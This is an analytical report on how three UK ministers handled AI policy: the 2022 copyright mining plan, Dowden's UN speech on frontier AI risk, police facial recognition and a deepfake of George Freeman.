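The government sided with the researchers and companies. On 28 June 2022 it announced that it planned to allow text and data mining "for any purpose", in the words of the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* page. Under this plan, a newspaper could still charge an AI company for a subscription, but once the company had paid, it could copy the articles to train a system. The newspaper could not refuse that use or charge extra for it.

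The plan went further than EU law, which also permits commercial text and data mining but lets copyright owners reserve their rights. Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*, a commentary by copyright scholars, noted that British owners could not opt out or override the exception by contract. The scholars called the plan "commendable" and thought it would help research and investment.

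Freeman also approved, at least in public. He said in the UK government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, that the new rules would "act as a catalyst for our innovators to flourish". Dame Wendy Hall, then acting chair of the AI Council, welcomed them in the same release.

The creative industries were furious. The trade body UK Music called the plan "music laundering", and a House of Lords committee described it as "misguided" and told the government to drop it immediately. Damian Collins, who was briefly technology minister after Philp, told MPs that the outcome of the consultation had surprised him. He said the government had chosen the most extreme option and seemed to have dismissed the rights holders' concerns completely.

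### Freeman's two accounts

On 1 February 2023 Freeman, who was science minister again under Rishi Sunak, had to explain the plan to MPs in another Westminster Hall debate. He told them that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". When the Labour MP John Spellar pressed him, he admitted that other ministers had not yet formally agreed to this, but he and Julia Lopez, the minister responsible at DCMS, had made up their minds.

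He then offered an explanation. The proposals "were published after I left Government", he said, during a period of turmoil.

That is wrong, because the government published them on 28 June and Freeman resigned nine days later, on 7 July. The consultation page records no later update that he might have had in mind. He may have misremembered, since the two events were close together and he was out of office for much of the row that followed. But he was the minister in charge on the day, and the press release quoted his endorsement. The quote is good evidence that he had not yet left, though only weak evidence of how keen he was, since officials often draft such quotes.

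His claim that the plan had provoked a response "that we did not hear when they were being drafted" is also doubtful. Earlier in the same speech, he recalled rights holders arguing in the consultation for no change at all. The government had heard the objection and decided against it, although it may not have expected so much anger.

The rest of his account is more convincing. The Intellectual Property Office had put its case to ministers "in good faith", he said, noting that the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had wider copyright exceptions than Britain. Researchers had also complained that they often could not find out who owned online material and so could not ask for permission. Collins objected that none of them had gone as far as the British plan. Freeman agreed that the rules had to suit a country with such large creative industries.

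Two years later, in the Times article *We can harness AI without sacrificing creative industries* (26 February), Freeman (2025) gave a different account. He wrote that the AI industry had lobbied him in 2022 to "wave through" text and data mining freedoms, and that he had "refused". He and his fellow AI minister at DCMS had felt the industry was not taking the creative sector's concerns seriously enough.

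The accuracy of this depends on which part of 2022 Freeman meant, because he was a minister twice that year, until July and again from late October. It fits the second period well. He had told MPs that he and Lopez met promptly after his return and wrote to colleagues to stop the plan. In a written answer in July 2023, he likewise said that anyone copying protected work should get permission or a licence unless an exception applied.

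Opposition from Freeman does not fit the first period, because in June 2022 the government announced almost exactly what the industry wanted and he publicly supported it. He might have resisted in private and lost the argument, but he did not say so in February 2023, when it would have been a much better defence than getting the date wrong. Most likely, he backed the plan in June, saw the reaction, and refused to go on with it in the autumn. Changing his mind would not be discreditable, but the article leaves out the June plan, so a reader of The Times would think he had opposed the idea all along.

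### Copyright after Freeman

The Times article appeared the day after another copyright consultation closed. The Labour government elected in 2024 had revived the idea in a milder form, an exception for AI training that copyright owners could opt out of. This time there were 11,520 responses. Most rejected the proposal, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many in the creative industries thought an opt-out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers objected that other countries would still be more permissive.

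In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out and would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work. It admitted that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affected AI in Britain, and it intended to gather more. Freeman had already mentioned a lack of data in 2023.

The government also expected most training to take place in countries with the most permissive laws. If so, the 2022 plan might not have brought much AI development to Britain, because companies could already train elsewhere. For the same reason, dropping the plan gave British artists less protection than they might have hoped.

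On 18 March the technology secretary confirmed that the government no longer had a preferred option (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). The secretary also promised further work on digital replicas of people, labels for AI-generated content, creators' control over their work and help for independent artists. In May the government said it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith. The 2014 exception therefore remains in place, and a company that copies protected work in Britain to train a commercial AI system still generally needs a licence.

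On 13 October 2026 Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would begin the consultation on digital replicas it had planned for the summer. Dinenage had been the minister for digital policy at DCMS until Philp took over in 2021.

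## What they have said about AI since

Dowden, Philp and Freeman all spoke about AI again after the Johnson government fell. Dowden did so as deputy prime minister under Rishi Sunak, Philp as policing minister and then shadow home secretary, and Freeman mainly as a backbencher after someone faked a video of him.

### Dowden at the United Nations

In 2021 Dowden announced the strategy as a source of growth and jobs. In August 2023 he told The Times that AI was "a total revolution", faster and more extensive than the industrial revolution. According to STV News' *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'*, he expected AI to transform almost every part of life within years, and some parts within months.

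He was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs, saying it would do "the boring bits". He compared the change to the arrival of the motor car, pointed out that employers were short of workers, and said the government should help people move to new jobs. But his own claim about speed weakens the comparison with cars, because if AI changes work in years or months, people will have much less time to retrain than they had when cars replaced horses.

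Security worried Dowden more. He said AI could "shortcut hacking" and help disaffected people do more damage. He added that ministers should not overstate such risks and should act "on an evidential basis". This sounds like Philp's test at the launch, but Dowden was talking about a danger he already wanted the government to deal with.

He went much further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2023, exactly two years after the strategy came out. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) said the main risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". His examples included attacks on biosecurity, cyber attacks and "losing control of the machines themselves". He noted that many people thought developers could neither explain nor predict what their systems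 did. He said the leading companies nevertheless aimed to build superintelligence, and that some of their staff thought it was only a few years away.

Dowden responded to anyone who thought this was science fiction by quoting a statement by hundreds of AI developers and academics that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He called this an "expert consensus", which is too strong, because a list of signatures shows that many experts are worried but not how many disagree. The ministers' launch texts had all left out the strategy's warning about non-aligned AGI, but Dowden, as deputy prime minister, was now making much the same point to the world's governments.

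Dowden also rejected the usual practice of regulating a technology after it has spread. He said guardrails for AI had to develop "in a parallel process with the technological progress". This is nearly the opposite of Philp's promise to act on harm "where there is evidence it exists".

His proposals were more cautious than his account of the problem. He wanted governments to agree on the worst risks at the AI Safety Summit that Britain was hosting in November, and to meet more than once a year after that. He also wanted a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that was learning to test models for dangerous abilities. Companies "must not mark their own homework", he said, but he did not say what should happen if a company failed the government's tests. The White Paper published six months earlier had given regulators no new powers, and Dowden did not ask for any at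 the UN.

Dowden also ruled out slowing down, saying, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." A reasonable defence of this position is that a government has to be able to test a model before it can write sensible rules for it. But his argument still depended on companies voluntarily acting on the test results, even though he had just described them as competing in a global race.

### Dowden on the civil service

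By early 2024 Sunak had asked Dowden to spread AI through the public sector. Dowden told civil servants in December 2023 that AI posed "huge risks" but also offered enormous opportunities, according to Global Government Forum's *AI key to ‘transform productivity’ of the civil service* (2024). In a speech at Imperial College London two months later, he talked almost entirely about the opportunities. He said AI was potentially a "silver bullet" and cited an estimate by the think tank IPPR that it could save £24 billion a year (*Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*).

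Most of the speech was about the Incubator for AI, a team of 30 specialists that he planned to expand to 70. It had started ten pilots. One looked for fraud and error in pharmacies, which he said cost £1 billion a year, and another summarised responses to government consultations, which he thought could save up to £80 million. A third was meant to move asylum seekers out of hotels faster. Departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with the team.

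The short passage on risk covered bias, misinformation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He proposed human oversight as the remedy, with AI making suggestions and people deciding. He did not return to loss of control, but the speech was about paperwork, so the omission is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it.

Dowden also promised that this was "not about replacing real people with robots". Earlier that day he had told journalists that AI was "the only way" to a sustainable cut in civil service numbers. Markson (2024) reported in *Dowden* that the government wanted 66,000 fewer posts. Ministers could try to keep both promises by leaving posts unfilled when people leave, but Dowden did not say that they would. In 2021 Freeman had offered "redeployment rather than unemployment", whereas Dowden counted a smaller workforce among the benefits.

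Fran Heathcote, who led the civil service union PCS, accused him of wanting mass job losses and "for the machine to be in charge". The second charge is unfair, since he had told The Times that ministers would never hand decisions to AI. But it does point to a practical problem. If a department cuts staff because AI prepares the cases, each remaining official has more cases to check and can end up approving them without checking them properly. The union wanted workers to share the gains through shorter hours and higher pay.

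Dowden raised AI again from the back benches on 20 May 2026. Frontier models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and he asked what contact the government had with the companies developing them, "particularly Anthropic", and whether it would change its cyber security bill. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government's AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model before deployment. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that Narayan also said the bill already covered data centres and that he would keep the matter under review.

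Dowden's public view of AI risk changed between 2021 and 2023. It is hard to say how much of the change was his own, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and Sunak had made AI safety a priority. Cyber security seems the most likely to be a personal concern, because he raised it in the 2023 interview and again in 2026, when he no longer spoke for the government.

### Philp and police facial recognition

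By May 2023, Philp was policing minister at the Home Office and wanted every police force to use facial recognition. He was also interested in putting it on body cameras. Biometric Update's *Policing Minister pushes for facial recognition in all UK police forces* reported that critics considered the technology inaccurate and some of its uses illegal.

The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) distinguishes three types:

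- **Retrospective:** after an incident, officers compare a face from CCTV, a phone or a dashcam with stored images.
- **Live:** cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.
- **Operator-initiated:** an officer photographs someone and checks who they are on the spot.

Philp promoted all three in a letter to police chiefs on 29 October 2023. He asked them to use live cameras more widely and to double their retrospective searches by May 2024, to more than 200,000 according to The Independent. In *Letter to police on AI enabled facial recognition searches*, Philp (2023) also looked forward to street checks in "near real time", with safeguards, and to "seamless searching" of every image database the police could access. The last idea may matter most for privacy, because searching more databases covers more people, some of whom may never have committed a crime.

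His best accuracy figure came from Croydon, the south London borough where he is an MP. In a letter to a Labour MP (*Minister Philp to Jess Phillips MP Criminal Justice Bill*), he recalled saying that two live deployments there in December 2023 had produced 17 alerts, all accurate. That is a good result from a small sample. A system that got one alert in ten wrong would still have about a one in six chance of getting all 17 right.

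Philp used a different measure in a Westminster Hall debate on the technology on 13 November 2024, when he was shadow home secretary. He said he thought the Bridges court case had set a standard for false positives of one in 1,000, according to Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024). A false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system flags by mistake. A low rate is a poor guide to how often the police stop the wrong person. Suppose 10,000 people who are not on the list walk past a camera, along with five who are. At one in 1,000, the system flags ten people by mistake, so even if it also catches all five wanted people, two out of three alerts are wrong. Croydon's record was far better than that.

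A low overall error rate can also hide bias, because most of the mistakes may involve one ethnic group. The Bridges case is awkward for Philp on this point. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Privacy International and other groups wrote to the home secretary about live facial recognition in January 2024. Philp (2024) replied on 20 March that the police could use it "effectively and lawfully", with "appropriate safeguards" and under "a comprehensive legal framework". A later government was less sure about the framework and consulted on a new one. Its consultation paper, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, supports Philp's claim that the technology is effective. The Metropolitan Police recorded 962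 arrests from live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of which involved violence against women and girls. But the arrest figures can't settle the argument about liberty, because they don't show how many people the cameras scanned or how many innocent people officers stopped.

In opposition, Philp went from encouraging police forces to use facial recognition to proposing that ministers should be able to make them run a suspect's image through facial recognition databases. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties* called this a "reckless blanket endorsement" and a waste of police resources. It also compared retrospective searches to taking fingerprints, a comparison that helps both sides. Philp might reply that the police take fingerprints routinely, but detailed laws also control when they may take them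 and how long they may keep them. The group's objection seems stronger against live cameras, which scan everyone who passes, than against a search for someone the police already suspect.

Philp's view of risk seems to have changed very little. He was as reluctant to add rules for the police as he had been for AI companies at the strategy's launch, and he eventually wanted to make the use of AI compulsory.

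### Freeman's deepfake

In October 2025 a deepfake video appeared online in which Freeman seemed to announce that he was leaving the Conservatives for Reform UK. The fact-checking charity Full Fact noticed that the speech was unnaturally even and concluded that someone had probably used AI to match his lips to false words. Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* also mentions a second suspected fake, in which he seemed to talk about seizing Norfolk farmland for development.

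Freeman wrote in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake* that thousands of his constituents had seen the video and that Meta, which owns Facebook, had refused to remove it because it did not break the company's guidelines. When he put out a denial, some people asked whether that was fake too. He did not know whether a local prankster or an organised opponent had made the video.

The police response is less clear. *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action* (Robson and Sennitt, 2025) reported that Norfolk officers were "working with his team". *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) instead names the Metropolitan Police and adds that the force found no crime under existing law. Freeman gave MPs a fuller account on 2 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). He said that the police and prosecutors had encouraged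 him to bring a test case, but that he would have had to argue that the video had damaged him psychologically, and he was not willing to tell his constituents that he could not take a joke.

That is a good argument for changing the law. The harm he described was to voters, who were misled about which party their MP belonged to, and it depends little on his own state of mind. To counter political disinformation, he backed the Labour MP Emily Darlington's amendments to the bill. He also asked for a wider law to protect every citizen from identity theft.

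In a later PoliticsHome article, *As the first MP to be deepfaked*, he called for a "fundamental right to identity protection" and cited Danish proposals to protect people's likenesses through copyright law. He was probably not the first, as fake audio of Keir Starmer had circulated in 2023. In both articles he also repeated his claim to have resisted the technology industry over copyright in 2022, but did not mention the plan he had endorsed that June.

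Freeman wanted to protect satire, which makes a law on deepfakes difficult to write. He compared deepfakes to impersonating a police officer, which is a crime. The comparison suggests that a law could punish people who mean to deceive and leave obvious jokes alone. But intent is hard to prove when the maker is anonymous, and Freeman himself could not tell whether his case was a prank.

In the Lords at the end of November 2026, the government rejected a ban on political deepfakes after Baroness Hazarika cited Freeman's case. According to Mortimer, it argued that there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online. This is a serious problem for a platform that has to check millions of videos, but a weaker objection to a law like Freeman's, because in a single case the victim can say he never spoke the words and investigators can look for the original footage.

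The strategy had listed deepfakes as an existing threat in 2021. Full Fact's *Political deepfakes* cites a 2024 survey by the regulator Ofcom in which 56% of people were worried about the effect of deepfakes on the general election, and 46% were unsure whether they had seen one. Philp's condition for acting was evidence that a harm exists. That condition had been met for at least a year by the time of the Lords debate, but ministers still declined to ban deepfakes.

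Of the three, Freeman has moved furthest towards regulation. He still thinks AI can be a force "for good or ill", and he was already calling for a "race to the top" in standards in 2021. But he now tells Parliament that it must choose between light regulation and "clear, values-based rules", and he wants the rules. His experience with the video was clearly a major reason for the shift. The technology had also changed, and a prankster could now do what might once have taken an organised campaign.
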